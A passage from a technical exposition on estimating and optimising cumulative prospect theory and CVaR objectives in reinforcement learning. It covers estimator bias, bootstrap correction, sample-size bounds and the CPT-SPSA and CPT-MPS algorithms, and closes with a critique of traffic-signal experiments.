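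This test cannot detect returns sorted in the wrong order, since every weight is 1/n. The CVaR weight functions expose that error because they should give −3 on the ten returns, while code that sorts from largest to smallest gives 7.5. A sample of identical returns is also worth trying. If all ten returns equal 1, the CPT value at the median parameters must be 1, but the February 2016 weights give 0.71.

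Once the code is correct, the designer can measure how the estimate changes with the number of returns, for example by splitting the sample in half, computing the estimate on each half and comparing the average of the two estimates with the full-sample estimate. For CVaR, the average of the halves can never be lower than the full-sample estimate, because CVaR is convex in the return distribution and the full sample is an equal mixture of its halves. Averaged over all ways of splitting the ten returns into two fives, the 20% CVaR of the halves is −2.67, compared with −3 for the full sample. If the bias is roughly proportional to 1/n, as in the uniform case, doubling n halves it, so the bias remaining at n = 10 is about equal to this difference of 0.33.

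The rule does not work for CPT, because a steep weight function makes the bias shrink more slowly. For the event of probability 0.001, doubling n from 100 to 200 raises the average estimated weight from 0.0054 to 0.0071. At n = 1,000 it is 0.0117, still about a fifth below the true 0.0145. A small change after doubling therefore does not show that the estimate is close to the true value.

The bootstrap estimates the bias without any new episodes. The designer draws n returns at random from the existing sample, with replacement, and recomputes the estimate. Repeating this many times gives an average estimate T*. If T is the original estimate, T* − T estimates the bias, and the corrected estimate is 2T − T*. CVaR does not require resampling, because Kim and Hardy used a formula that gives the average over all possible resamples. They also proved that the correction always moves a CVaR estimate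 in the right direction. Kim (2010), in *Bias correction for estimated distortion risk measure using the bootstrap*, extended the proof to all distortion risk measures with a concave distortion function.

In the ten-return example, the average 20% CVaR over all resamples is −2.56, so the estimated bias is +0.44 and the corrected CVaR is −3.44. Kim and Hardy cite a rule of thumb that the correction is worth making if the estimated bias exceeds a quarter of the bootstrap standard error, which is the standard deviation of the estimates across resamples. Here the standard error is 1.19 and the ratio is 0.37, so the correction is worth making by this rule.

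The correction adds noise. In Kim and Hardy's put option example with 200 losses, it removed nearly all the bias, but the root mean square error, which combines bias and random error, rose from 17.1% to 17.3%. *An asymptotic analysis of the bootstrap bias correction* finds that the relative error of the bootstrap's bias estimate shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/4). For a smooth distribution, methods that first estimate the density near the quantile can almost reach n^(−1/2). Kim and Hardy advise against using the correction for VaR in the tail, where it sometimes increased the bias.

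For CPT, the designer should bootstrap the gains and losses separately, because the net value can hide errors in both. In the example, the average over resamples is 1.90 for the gains, down from 2.07, and 1.65 for the losses, down from 1.82. These two errors of about 0.17 each almost cancel, so the CPT value changes by only 0.01, but they need not cancel for another policy. Kim's proof does not cover an inverse-S weight function, so the correction could go in the wrong direction.

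No resampling method can correct for an event that is missing from the sample, because every resample lacks it too. The rare gain is missing from nine out of ten samples of 100 returns, and for those samples the bootstrap would estimate the bias from that event as zero. If the designer knows from other evidence that such an event is possible, they can run more episodes or simulate the event deliberately and give it its known probability.

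## How many returns an accurate estimate needs

The bootstrap describes the designer's existing sample and cannot guarantee that the estimate is close to the true value. A concentration inequality provides a guarantee by limiting the probability ρ that an estimate from n independent returns misses the true value by more than ε. It holds for every return distribution of a given kind. The standard inequality for CPT requires far more returns than estimating a mean does, and the number grows faster as ε shrinks. Some weight functions do need that many returns, but Tversky and Kahneman's do not. For returns with the same range, a 5% CVaR is harder to estimate than the CPT value.

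These inequalities assume the designer fixed θ before running the episodes. If an algorithm chose θ using the same returns, the estimate tends to be too favourable and its error bound needs an extra term. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson, 2020) derives such a term for CVaR. The term grows with the distance between the distribution the algorithm learned and a starting distribution chosen without the data.

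### A bound for every Hölder weight function

Let F be the distribution function of the return and F̂ the one computed from the n sampled returns. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits the largest gap between them:

P( sup over z of |F̂(z) − F(z)| > t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

Jie and colleagues convert this into a bound for CPT. Consider the gains, and suppose that their utilities never exceed M. If the largest gap is t, the Hölder condition limits the error in each weighted tail probability to H·t^h. The CPT integral runs from 0 to M, so the error in the total for gains is at most HM·t^h. An error above ε therefore requires a gap above (ε/HM)^(1/h), and the DKW inequality gives

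P( |error| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp( −2n (ε/HM)^(2/h) ).

Setting the right-hand side equal to ρ gives the number of returns that is certainly enough:

n = ½ ln(2/ρ) · (HM/ε)^(2/h).

The proof covers only one side of the objective, either gains or losses. When a policy can produce both, the two errors can add up, so M should be the largest utility of a gain plus the largest utility of a loss. The choice of M matters because doubling it multiplies n by 2^(2/h), which is 9.7 for h = 0.61.

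The February 2016 text by Prashanth and colleagues has 4H²M²/ε^(2/h) in place of the power of HM/ε. That formula cannot be right for h below 1, because n should not depend on the units of reward. Measuring rewards in cents instead of dollars multiplies both M and ε by 100, which changes n in the 2016 formula.

With M = 1 and ε = ρ = 0.05 on one side of the objective, estimating the mean (H = h = 1) takes 738 returns. For Tversky and Kahneman's gain curve, h = η = 0.61. The curve is steepest at p = 1, where 1 − w(1 − s) is close to s^η/η for small s, so the smallest valid H is 1/η, or about 1.64. The formula then gives about 172,000 returns. The loss curve, with η = 0.69, needs about 32,000. The weight function of a 5% CVaR is Lipschitz with constant 1/α = 20, so CVaR needs about 295,000.

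The order changes at ε = 0.01, where the mean needs 18,400 returns, CVaR 7.4 million and the CPT gains 34 million. According to this bound, CPT needs more returns than CVaR whenever ε is below about 0.033.

### Sharper bounds for CVaR

The general bound requires n proportional to 1/α² for CVaR, but n proportional to 1/α is enough. About αn of the n returns fall in the tail, and the average of αn independent draws from the tail has an error of order 1/√(αn). The number of returns in the tail also varies from sample to sample by about √(αn), which changes the estimate by an amount of order 1/√(αn). An accuracy of ε therefore needs n of order 1/(αε²).

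Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, proved the first inequalities of this kind for bounded returns, with a tighter one for estimates that are too optimistic. Mhammedi and colleagues report that Brown's other inequality depends on α less favourably than it should, and that Wang and Gao corrected this in 2010. They also give an explicit version. Rescale returns to losses between 0 and 1, let c be the true CVaR of the loss, and write x = ln(2/ρ)/(αn). With probability at least 1 − ρ, the true value exceeds the estimate by at most

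max( √(12cx/5), 3x ) + c( √(x/2) + x/3 ).

This covers only the dangerous error, in which the policy looks safer than it is. With α = ε = ρ = 0.05, it needs about 151,000 returns in the worst case (c = 1). If the tail losses average a tenth of the possible range (c = 0.1), about 9,400 are enough. The designer does not know c, but Mhammedi and colleagues show how to replace it with the estimate.

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derived limits that are usually tighter in practice. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) explains that the DKW inequality yields an alternative distribution that is, with high probability, worse than the true one, and that the CVaR of this alternative is the limit. To calculate it, the designer computes m = √(ln(1/ρ)/(2n)), moves probability m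 from the best sampled returns to the worst possible return, and takes the CVaR of the result. Only the worst possible return has to be known in advance, so returns need no upper limit.

The calculation also shows when a sample is too small to give a useful guarantee. At ρ = 0.05 and n = 10,000, m is 0.012, so the worst possible return makes up about a quarter of a 5% tail. With fewer than 600 returns, m exceeds 0.05 and the worst possible return makes up the whole tail, so the guaranteed CVaR is just that return, which the designer knew before running any episodes.

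Thomas and Learned-Miller proved that their lower limit on the CVaR of a loss is tighter than Brown's whenever n exceeds 3. Their upper limit, which guards against optimism, was tighter in most of their experiments but can be looser. It has the less favourable dependence on α, because m/α shrinks only as 1/(α√n). *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) still calls these limits the state of the art. For anyone implementing them, *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrects a formula in Thomas and Learned-Miller's paper that confuses the upper and lower tails.

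The DKW inequality overstates how many returns an accurate CVaR estimate needs because it allows for the same gap between the estimated and true distributions at every level. The standard deviation of an estimated probability p̂ is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest at p = 1/2 and less than half as large at p = 0.05. CVaR depends only on the levels where p is at most α, where the DKW inequality overstates the noise. Whether the CPT bound is tight also depends on how noisy p̂ is at the levels that most affect the CPT value.

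### When the CPT bound is tight

Jie and colleagues proved that no estimator can improve on the exponent 2/h for every Hölder weight function. Their proof uses two return distributions that are hard to tell apart but have different CPT values. Under the first, the return is 1 with probability (1 + Δ)/2 and 0 otherwise. Under the second, it is 1 with probability (1 − Δ)/2. The weight function is infinitely steep at p = 1/2. For h = 1/2, for example, it is

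w(p) = ½ + √((p − ½)/2) for p above ½, and w(p) = ½ − √((½ − p)/2) for p below ½.

The two CPT values then differ by Δ^h. For any estimate, the error under one distribution plus the error under the other is at least Δ^h. An estimator can be accurate under both distributions only if the sample is enough to identify which one produced it.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how easily data can separate two distributions. For n returns it is at most 3nΔ² here, provided Δ is at most 1/2. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the two possible samples is then at most Δ√(3n/2). Le Cam's method combines these facts: in the worse of the two cases, the expected error is at least

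½ Δ^h ( 1 − Δ√(3n/2) ).

Choosing Δ = 1/√(6n) makes the bracket equal to 1/2, so the expected error is at least 1/(4(6n)^(h/2)). Reaching an expected error of ε therefore requires on the order of ε^(−2/h) returns, the same exponent as in the upper bound. However, the constants in the two bounds differ greatly. For h = 0.61 and ε = 0.05, the lower bound requires only 33 returns.

This proof depends on using a weight function that is steepest at p = 1/2, where p̂ is noisiest. But Tversky and Kahneman's curves are infinitely steep only at 0 and 1, where the noise in p̂ vanishes.

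### Why Tversky and Kahneman's weights need fewer returns

Jie and colleagues proved that n needs to grow only as ε^(−2) if the return takes finitely many values and the weight function is locally Lipschitz. Locally Lipschitz here means that near each cumulative probability F_k that occurs, w changes by at most L times the change in probability. Tversky and Kahneman's curves meet this condition at every probability strictly between 0 and 1. The sample size printed in the paper contains the factor ln(4K/M), where K is the number of possible values. This must be a mistake, because the factor is negative when M exceeds 4K. The DKW inequality gives a usable replacement, ½ ln(2/ρ)(LM/ε)², if L is the slope of the steepest line from the point (F_k, w(F_k)) to any other point on the curve.

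That version has the right exponent but still requires many returns for rare events. For a gain of 1 with probability 0.001, the steepest line runs to the origin and has slope 14.5, so the formula gives 154,000 returns at ε = ρ = 0.05. But the standard deviation of p̂ at p = 0.001 is only 0.032/√n. Multiplying it by 14.5 gives an error of about 0.46/√n, slightly less than the largest possible standard deviation of an ordinary estimated probability, 0.5/√n.

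The same calculation works at every level, for continuous returns as well as discrete ones. Let B be the smallest number for which

|w(x) − w(p)| ≤ B |x − p| / √(p(1 − p)) for all x and p.

The mean of (p̂ − p)² is p(1 − p)/n, so the root mean square error of w(p̂) is at most B/√n for every p. The root mean square of an integral is at most the integral of the root mean squares, so integrating from 0 to M gives a root mean square error of at most BM/√n for the whole estimate. If B is finite, n has to grow only as ε^(−2).

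Whether B is finite depends on η. For the power weight w(p) = p^η, which actuaries use in the proportional hazard premium, |x^η − p^η| is at most p^(η−1)|x − p|. The product of p^(η−1) and √(p(1 − p)) is at most p^(η−1/2), which never exceeds 1 if η is at least 1/2 but grows without limit as p approaches 0 if η is smaller. The same threshold applies to Tversky and Kahneman's curve, because w(p) behaves like p^η near 0 and 1 − w(p) behaves like (1 − p)^η/η near 1. Both median values of η, 0.61 and 0.69, are above the threshold. Numerically, B is 0.91 for gains and 0.68 for losses. The mean has B = 0.5, and CVaR has B = √((1 − α)/α), which is 4.36 at α = 5%.

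Chebyshev's inequality turns these values into sample sizes, n = B²M²/(ρε²). The table uses M = 1 and ε = ρ = 0.05 again.

| Objective | Enough, by the general bound | B | Enough, by the calculation with B | Needed for some return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 738 | 0.50 | 2,000 | 384 |
| CPT gains, η = 0.61 | 172,000 | 0.91 | 6,600 | 820 |
| CPT losses, η = 0.69 | 32,000 | 0.68 | 3,700 | 345 |
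| 5% CVaR | 295,000 | 4.36 | 152,000 | 26,000 |

Each figure in the last column comes from one difficult return distribution. For the mean, the return is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For CVaR, it is 0 with probability 0.045 and 1 otherwise. For CPT gains, it is 0 with probability 0.0037, or about once in 270 episodes, and 1 otherwise. The weight curve is so steep near certainty that this small risk lowers the value from 1 to 0.95. A sample with no 0s gives an estimate of 1, and a sample of fewer than 820 returns has more than a 5% chance of containing none.

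The true requirement for CPT gains therefore lies between 820 and 6,600 returns, compared with at least 26,000 for a 5% CVaR. Under the general bound, the two requirements are within a factor of two at ε = 0.05, and CPT needs more returns than CVaR at ε = 0.01. Under the calculation with B, CVaR needs about 23 times as many returns as CPT at every ε, because both requirements grow as ε^(−2).

Chebyshev's inequality gives a loose bound when ρ is very small. For a 5% CVaR with ρ = 0.001, it requires 7.6 million returns, while the inequality of Mhammedi and colleagues requires about 312,000 for its one-sided guarantee. For CPT, the designer can divide the returns into k groups, compute the estimate in each and take the median. If each group has at least 4B²M²/ε² returns, a group's estimate misses by more than ε with probability at most 1/4, and the median does so with probability at most exp(−k/8).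 The total number of returns then grows only as ε^(−2) ln(1/ρ).

When η is below 1/2, the number of returns needed grows as ε^(−1/η), which is faster than the ordinary ε^(−2) but slower than the general bound of ε^(−2/η). A gain with probability 1/n is missing from about 37% of samples of size n, and missing it causes an error of about M/n^η. Up to a constant factor, no distribution of returns in the same range gives a larger error.

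These figures all measure absolute error relative to M. A gain with probability 0.001 has a weight of 0.0145, so an estimate that ignores it is still within 0.05 of the true value when M = 1. If that gain has a utility of 1,000, ignoring it causes an error of 14.5. The designer should set ε according to the differences between the policies being compared, which may be a very small fraction of M.

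### Prelec's weight function

Jie and colleagues also mention a weight function that Drazen Prelec recommended in 1998:

w(p) = exp( −(−ln p)^η ), with η between 0 and 1.

It has the same inverted-S shape, but their theorem does not cover it, because it is not Hölder continuous at 0 for any exponent. To see this, write y = −ln p and compare w(p) with p^h:

w(p)/p^h = exp( hy − y^η ).

As p approaches 0, y grows without limit. Since η is below 1, hy − y^η also grows without limit, however small h is. The ratio is therefore unbounded, so no constant H satisfies the Hölder condition.

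A gain of 1 with probability 1/n is again missing from about 37% of samples, and the resulting error is now exp(−(ln n)^η), which shrinks more slowly than any power of n. With η = 0.65, this error falls below 0.01 at about 35,600 returns and below 0.001 at about 310 million. With Tversky and Kahneman's gain curve, it falls below 0.001 at about 83,000. The two curves look alike on a graph, and choice experiments provide little evidence about probabilities this small, so the designer's choice of formula can determine how many episodes a worst-case guarantee requires.

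Under Prelec's weights, no sample size that grows as a power of 1/ε is enough for every return distribution on [0, M]. The error can still shrink as 1/√n for a particular distribution, such as the uniform distribution on [0, M].

### Unbounded returns

Without a limit M, the CPT value may be infinite, as in the earlier example of a gain that exceeds z with probability 1/z². Jie and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the integral of P(u⁺(R) > z)^γ is finite for some γ no larger than the Hölder exponent, and likewise for losses. If the probability of a return above x falls as x^(−k), the value of the gains under Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters is finite only when k exceeds σ/η = 1.44. For losses with the same kind of tail, k must exceed 1.28, whereas it need only exceed 1 for the mean to be finite.

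The ordinary 1/√n rate requires much lighter tails. The noise at a level with tail probability p is of order p^(η−1/2)/√n, and its integral over all levels is finite only if k exceeds σ/(η − ½), which is 8 for gains and about 4.6 for losses. Gains with k = 3 have finite variance, but the error of their estimated CPT value shrinks as n^(−0.32), so ten times as many returns only halve it. The error shrinks this slowly because the sample contains no information about the part of the integral beyond the largest sampled return. Heavy-tailed gains do not affect CVaR. For heavy-tailed losses, CVaR is finite if k > 1, and its estimate has the 1/√n rate if k > 2.

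Most published bounds for unbounded returns assume sub-Gaussian tails, meaning tails that fall at least as fast as those of a normal distribution. Jie and colleagues prove their sub-Gaussian bound by cutting the CPT integral off at n^c and choosing c to balance the two resulting errors. Their equation for c gives h/(2 + h), but the paper prints 1/(2 + h). Prashanth and Bhat (2019), in *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates*, restate the bound with the corrected exponent:

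2n exp( −n^(h/(2+h)) ) + 2 exp( −n^(h/(2+h)) (ε/2H)^(2/h) ).

For Tversky and Kahneman's gain curve and ε = ρ = 0.05, the second term requires about 10²⁸ returns, so the bound is useless for planning an experiment, although it does prove convergence.

Prashanth and Bhat replace the DKW inequality with a bound on the Wasserstein distance between F̂ and F, which is the total area between the two distribution functions. A few extreme returns can change this area only in proportion to their size and frequency, so the method also works for unbounded returns. For a sub-Gaussian return, the probability that the distance exceeds t is at most a constant times exp(−c·n·t²), where c depends on how spread out the return is.

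The step from distance to objective is simplest for CVaR. In the Rockafellar-Uryasev form with b fixed, CVaR depends on the average of max(b − R, 0). This function never changes faster than R does, so its average changes by at most the Wasserstein distance. Dividing by α and taking the best b gives

|difference in CVaR| ≤ (Wasserstein distance)/α.

The CVaR estimate for a sub-Gaussian return is therefore off by more than ε with probability at most a constant times exp(−c·n·α²ε²). The earlier *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) gave a one-sided bound whose constants depend on the density of the return. Prashanth and Bhat's constants depend only on the sub-Gaussian parameter, but their paper does not give the values. Mhammedi and colleagues obtain a bound with explicit constants, which also contains α². They conjecture that α can replace α², as it can for bounded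 returns.

The factor 1/α² can greatly overstate how many returns a CVaR estimate needs. For normally distributed returns, the large-sample variance of the 5% CVaR estimate is 6.1 times that of the sample mean, so estimating CVaR as accurately as the mean takes about six times as many returns. The factor 1/α² gives 400 times as many.

For CPT, Prashanth and Bhat first replace every return outside a range [−τ, τ] with 0. Within the range, the error at each level is at most H · (gap)^h. By Jensen's inequality, the average of (gap)^h is at most (average gap)^h, so the total error is of order (Wasserstein distance)^h · τ^(1−h). For bounded returns, the number of returns needed is then of order ε^(−2/h), as with the DKW inequality. For sub-Gaussian returns, they let τ grow as √(ln n), which increases the number needed only by logarithmic factors. This is a large improvement on the 2018 bound,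 but the exponent is just as pessimistic because the new bound also doesn't account for where the weight function is steep.

Their CPT result also assumes that the slope of the utility function stays between two positive constants. Tversky and Kahneman's power function with σ = 0.88 violates this assumption because its slope is infinite at the reference point and approaches zero for large gains. To use the theorem, a designer would have to make the utility function linear near the reference point and beyond some large return.

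Prashanth and Bhat extend both sets of results to tails that fall only exponentially. For heavier tails, *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) gives a CVaR bound that also decays exponentially in n. The bound assumes a bounded moment and applies to an estimator that truncates the returns.

Many reinforcement learning tasks have bounded rewards and a fixed number of steps, so M is finite and the designer can calculate it. But this M may be far larger than any return that occurs. Returns from a 1,000-step episode with rewards between −1 and 1 have a possible range of 2,000, even if nearly all of them lie within 50 of each other. Because n grows with (M/ε)², using the possible range instead of the typical one multiplies n by 1,600. The designer can use the smaller range only with evidence from outside the sample that rules out extreme returns.

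## Optimising CPT by perturbing the policy's parameters

Training compares the CPT values of many policies, so the designer needs to know how the value changes with the policy's parameters θ. The simplest way to find out is to change θ slightly and estimate the value again. Prashanth and colleagues built the training algorithm CPT-SPSA on this idea. It estimates the gradient with simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which James Spall published in 1992, and treats the policy and its environment as a black box that turns θ into returns.

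### One iteration of CPT-SPSA

Iteration k has four steps.

1. Draw a vector Δ of d random signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. Run m_k episodes with parameters θ + δ_k Δ and another m_k with θ − δ_k Δ. Compute the CPT estimate Ĉ of each batch from its sorted returns.
3. Estimate each component i of the gradient as ĝ_i = [ Ĉ(θ + δ_k Δ) − Ĉ(θ − δ_k Δ) ] / (2 δ_k Δ_i).
4. Replace θ with Π(θ + γ_k ĝ), where γ_k is the step size and the projection Π moves any point outside the allowed set Θ to the nearest point inside it.

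The two-armed example from the first section has one parameter, the probability θ of gambling. Perturbing θ = 0.5 by δ = 0.1 in each direction gives true CPT values of 0.017 at θ = 0.6 and 0.065 at θ = 0.4. Their difference divided by 2δ = 0.2 is −0.239, close to the true gradient of −0.235. The update therefore lowers θ towards the optimum at 0.26.

With more parameters, the algorithm still needs only two batches, whereas perturbing each parameter separately would take 2d. To see why one difference is enough, expand C around θ:

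[ C(θ + δΔ) − C(θ − δΔ) ] / (2δΔ_i) = ∂_i C + Σ over j ≠ i of (Δ_j/Δ_i) ∂_j C + (an error of order δ²).

The signs are independent, so each ratio Δ_j/Δ_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the middle sum averages to zero. For example, if the true gradient is (3, 1), the estimate is (4, 4) when the two signs agree and (2, −2) when they differ. Neither estimate is close to the true gradient, but their average equals it.

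### Why the batches must grow

Ordinary SPSA assumes that each measurement of the objective has zero-mean error. Such errors average out over many iterations, even with one episode per batch. The CPT estimate is biased, and this bias does not average out. If the batch size is fixed at m, the algorithm improves the expected value of the CPT estimate computed from m returns, instead of the true CPT value.

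This can lead to a different policy. With one return per batch, every sampled probability is 0 or 1, and the weight functions leave both unchanged. The algorithm then maximises expected utility, which in the two-armed example is −1.27θ, so it learns never to gamble. With ten returns per batch, the average estimate is still negative for every θ above 0, so it is again highest at θ = 0. With 100 returns, the average estimate at θ = 0.26 is positive, but only about 0.026, compared with a true value of 0.074.

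Dividing by δ makes the problem worse. If the two CPT estimates have errors ψ⁺ and ψ⁻, these add (ψ⁺ − ψ⁻)/(2δΔ_i) to component i of the gradient estimate. The expansion above becomes exact only as δ shrinks towards zero, but a smaller δ magnifies whatever bias remains. The batch therefore has to grow fast enough for the bias to shrink faster than δ.

Jie and colleagues show that, for bounded utilities, the average error of an estimate from m returns is at most a constant times m^(−h/2), where h is the Hölder exponent of the weight functions. Let the batch size grow as k^ν and the perturbation shrink as k^(−g). The error in the gradient is then at most a constant times

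k^(−νh/2) / k^(−g) = k^(g − νh/2),

which tends to zero if g < νh/2. The random noise imposes another limit, because the sum of (γ_k/δ_k)² over all iterations must be finite. With step sizes proportional to 1/k, the terms of this sum are proportional to k^(2g − 2), so g must also be less than 1/2.

Both papers reverse the inequality between g and ν, although they state the underlying condition correctly. The mistake matters to anyone who copies the suggested schedule. For example, g = 0.101, ν = 0.2 and h = 0.61 satisfy the printed version, but the bound on the gradient error then grows as k^0.04 instead of shrinking.

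Both papers use g = 0.101 in their traffic experiments. With h = 0.61, Tversky and Kahneman's value for gains, ν must then exceed 0.33. At ν = 0.35, the batch at iteration 500 is almost nine times as large as the first, and the 500 iterations take about 6.5 times as many episodes as they would if the batch stayed at its initial size.

This requirement is stricter than necessary for Tversky and Kahneman's curves. As the previous section showed, the estimation error for these curves shrinks as 1/√m when returns are bounded, so ν only has to exceed 2g, or about 0.20. An even smaller ν may work if the bias varies smoothly with θ, because most of the bias then cancels between the two nearby points.

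### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Jie and colleagues prove that, under this schedule, θ converges with probability 1 to a set of stationary points of the projected problem, where either the gradient is zero or the projection cancels the movement it would cause. The theorem assumes Hölder continuous weight functions, continuous and monotone utilities, and a CPT value that is a smooth function of θ with a bounded third derivative.

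The proof splits each update into the true gradient, a bias that vanishes and noise with mean zero. The step sizes add up to infinity, so the algorithm can travel as far as it needs to. The squares of γ_k/δ_k have a finite sum, so the total noise still to come tends to zero. In the long run, θ follows the path of a differential equation that always moves in the direction of the projected gradient. The CPT value cannot fall along this path, which rules out endless cycling. (The paper prints the equation with −∇C, which would describe minimisation, but its update rule correctly adds the gradient.)

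The paper's introduction claims the same convergence rate as for expected value, but the theorem gives no rate, so it does not establish how many iterations the algorithm needs. Later iterations also need more samples because the batches grow. The theorem does not guarantee the best policy either, since a stationary point can be a local maximum far below the global one.

Jie and colleagues also warn that θ can get stuck on the boundary of Θ. If the designer of the two-armed agent restricts θ to the range from 0.4 to 1, the algorithm stops at 0.4, where the gradient still points towards 0.26. A designer who gets a solution on the boundary therefore has reason to widen the allowed set and run the algorithm again.

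The smoothness assumption also needs checking, because a continuously differentiable policy does not guarantee it, even with finitely many states and actions. Jie and colleagues write that it does, but the two-armed example is a counterexample. Its action probabilities are linear in θ, but its CPT value is infinitely steep at θ = 0 because w⁺ is infinitely steep there. A softmax policy, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of a score, avoids this problem if its parameters are bounded, because no action's probability can then reach 0 or 1.

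### How noise depends on δ and d

Let V/m be the variance of each CPT estimate. Apart from the error of order δ², the expected squared error of the whole gradient estimate is about

(d − 1) ‖∇C‖² + dV / (2mδ²).

The first term comes from perturbing all the parameters at once, and it remains even if the designer knows the CPT values exactly. It makes the estimate typically √d times as long as the true gradient. With 10,000 parameters, the estimate is about 100 times too long, and nearly all of it lies in irrelevant directions. The components in these directions cancel over many iterations only if the steps are small, so training slows down as d grows. Averaging the estimates from several sign vectors also reduces the error, but each extra vector requires two more batches.

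The second term comes from the limited number of returns. Halving δ quadruples it, so m must be four times as large to compensate. The convergence proof by Jie and colleagues has the same dependence on δ. They bound the noise in each component by a constant divided by δ², then multiply that bound by d.

Sampling noise can be large even with one parameter. In the two-armed example at θ = 0.5, with δ = 0.1 and 1,000 returns per batch, the standard deviation of the gradient estimate is 0.55, more than twice the size of the gradient, so updates often go in the wrong direction. With 10,000 returns, the standard deviation falls to about 0.18.

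A designer who controls the simulator's random seed can reduce this noise without running more episodes. If both batches use the same random numbers, many episodes have the same outcome at both points, so their errors cancel in the difference. In the example, this lowers the standard deviation at 1,000 returns from 0.55 to 0.24. Achieving the same reduction with independent batches would take more than five times as many returns.

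### A second-order variant

The speed of CPT-SPSA depends on the constant in the step size, and the right constant depends on the curvature of the objective. Prashanth and colleagues therefore also propose CPT-SPSA-N, which estimates the curvature and uses it to scale each step, as in Newton's method.

The variant draws a second, independent sign vector Δ̂ and estimates three CPT values instead of two: C⁺ and C⁻ at θ ± δ(Δ + Δ̂), and C⁰ at θ itself. The gradient formula does not change. The estimate of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is

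Ĥ_ij = (C⁺ + C⁻ − 2C⁰) / (δ² Δ_i Δ̂_j).

The algorithm keeps a running average of these matrices, adjusts it to be positive definite so that it has a usable inverse, and multiplies the gradient by that inverse. An earlier method by Spall needed four evaluations per iteration.

The published version has two errors. The average of Ĥ is twice the true Hessian, as an example with d = 1 confirms, so the denominator should contain 2δ². This error only changes the length of the steps. The more important error is a missing minus sign in the update. The Hessian is negative definite near a maximum, so the algorithm should adjust and invert its negative.

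The variant also needs larger batches, because it divides the bias of the CPT estimates by δ² instead of δ. Repeating the earlier derivation gives 2g < νh/2, so with g = 0.101 and h = 0.61, ν must exceed 0.66. The published theorem still uses the weaker condition from the first-order algorithm. The Hessian has d² entries, so the method is practical only for small d.

### A global search without gradients

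CPT-MPS (model-based parameter search) maintains a probability distribution over θ and gradually concentrates it on the best parameters, without following a gradient. Jie and colleagues adapted it from an algorithm that Chang and colleagues designed for objectives that are ordinary expectations.

The idea is easiest to see when the CPT values are known exactly. Start with any distribution g₀ that covers Θ, and choose a positive, increasing function 𝓗. Each round multiplies the density at θ by 𝓗(C(θ)) and rescales:

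g_k(θ) ∝ 𝓗(C(θ)) · g_(k−1)(θ).

If 𝓗 is 10% higher at one point than at another, the ratio of their densities grows by a factor of 1.1^50, or about 117, over 50 rounds. Eventually almost all the probability lies near the global maximum.

The practical algorithm approximates g_k with a multivariate normal distribution. In each iteration, it draws candidate values of θ, estimates each candidate's CPT value and fits a new normal distribution to the best candidates, giving more weight to those with higher CPT values. It draws a fixed share of the candidates from the initial distribution so that it keeps exploring the rest of Θ. The threshold for the best candidates must rise by at least a set amount in each iteration. If no threshold achieves this, the algorithm keeps the old one and increases the number of candidates by a fixed factor.

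Jie and colleagues prove that the mean of the normal distribution converges to the global optimum and its covariance to zero. Prashanth and colleagues state the assumption that this optimum is unique. The theorem also requires the number of returns per candidate to grow without limit.

That last condition is too weak for the proof, which sums the probabilities of mistaking estimation error for a real improvement. Each term in the sum contains the product of two successive candidate counts. Once improvements stop, these counts grow exponentially, so the number of returns per candidate must grow at least in proportion to k to keep the sum finite. The algorithm soon becomes impractical. With 100 initial candidates and a growth factor of 1.1, it has about 1.4 million candidates after 100 iterations without an improvement.

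Random exploration is also unlikely to find a small region of the parameter space when the number of dimensions d is large, because a region that spans a tenth of the range in every coordinate fills only 10^(−d) of a hypercube's volume. The guarantee of a global optimum is therefore useful mainly for policies with few parameters. Jie and colleagues did not test CPT-MPS in their experiments.

### Experiments on traffic signals

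Both papers tested CPT-SPSA on a traffic simulator in which the policy chooses the signals at junctions. Drivers compare their delay with the one they would expect under fixed signal timings, and count a shorter delay as a gain and a longer one as a loss. The algorithm estimates a CPT value for each path through the network and maximises the average of these values, weighted by the share of drivers on each path.

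Prashanth and colleagues trained separate policies to optimise the CPT value, expected utility (the same utilities without probability weighting) and average delay. They trained each policy for 200 iterations, then ran 100 test simulations. The policy trained on CPT achieved the highest CPT values, followed by those trained on expected utility and then average delay. Fixed timings had a CPT value of −46.14. A policy should do best on its own training objective, so the ranking mainly confirms that the algorithm can improve the CPT value in practice. The gap between the CPT and expected utility policies suggests that probability weighting affected what was learned.

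Jie and colleagues ran a new experiment with one junction and 12 paths, and dropped the comparison with expected utility. They trained each policy for 500 iterations and averaged the results over ten independent simulations.

| Training objective | Average delay | CPT value |
|---|---|---|
| Average delay | 111.67 | 53.31 |
| CPT value | 116.21 | 59.91 |

Training on CPT raised the CPT value by 12% and the average delay by 4%. It also removed the longest delays. On one path, delays reached about 525 under the policy trained on average delay, but only about 155 under the one trained on CPT. The table does not include standard errors, so it is unclear how precise these differences are.

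The convergence theorem does not apply to these runs. Both experiments kept the simulation length constant, at 500 steps in the 2016 paper and 5,000 in the 2018 paper, so the batches did not grow as the theorem requires. A 5,000-step simulation produced about 4,000 delays, or roughly 330 per path. Drivers in the same queue have correlated delays, so the samples are not independent either.

The perturbations were also large. In the 2018 experiment, each parameter had to lie between 0.1 and 1.0, but δ was 1.9/k^0.101, which is still 1.01 at iteration 500 and would take about 4.6 trillion iterations to fall to 0.1. Perturbed parameters therefore always fell outside the allowed range. If the code clipped them to the range, the algorithm was always comparing opposite corners of the hypercube. The results show that coarse comparisons between distant policies can be useful, but the experiment does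 not test the gradient estimate that the theory describes.

### Do CPT and the mean choose different optima?

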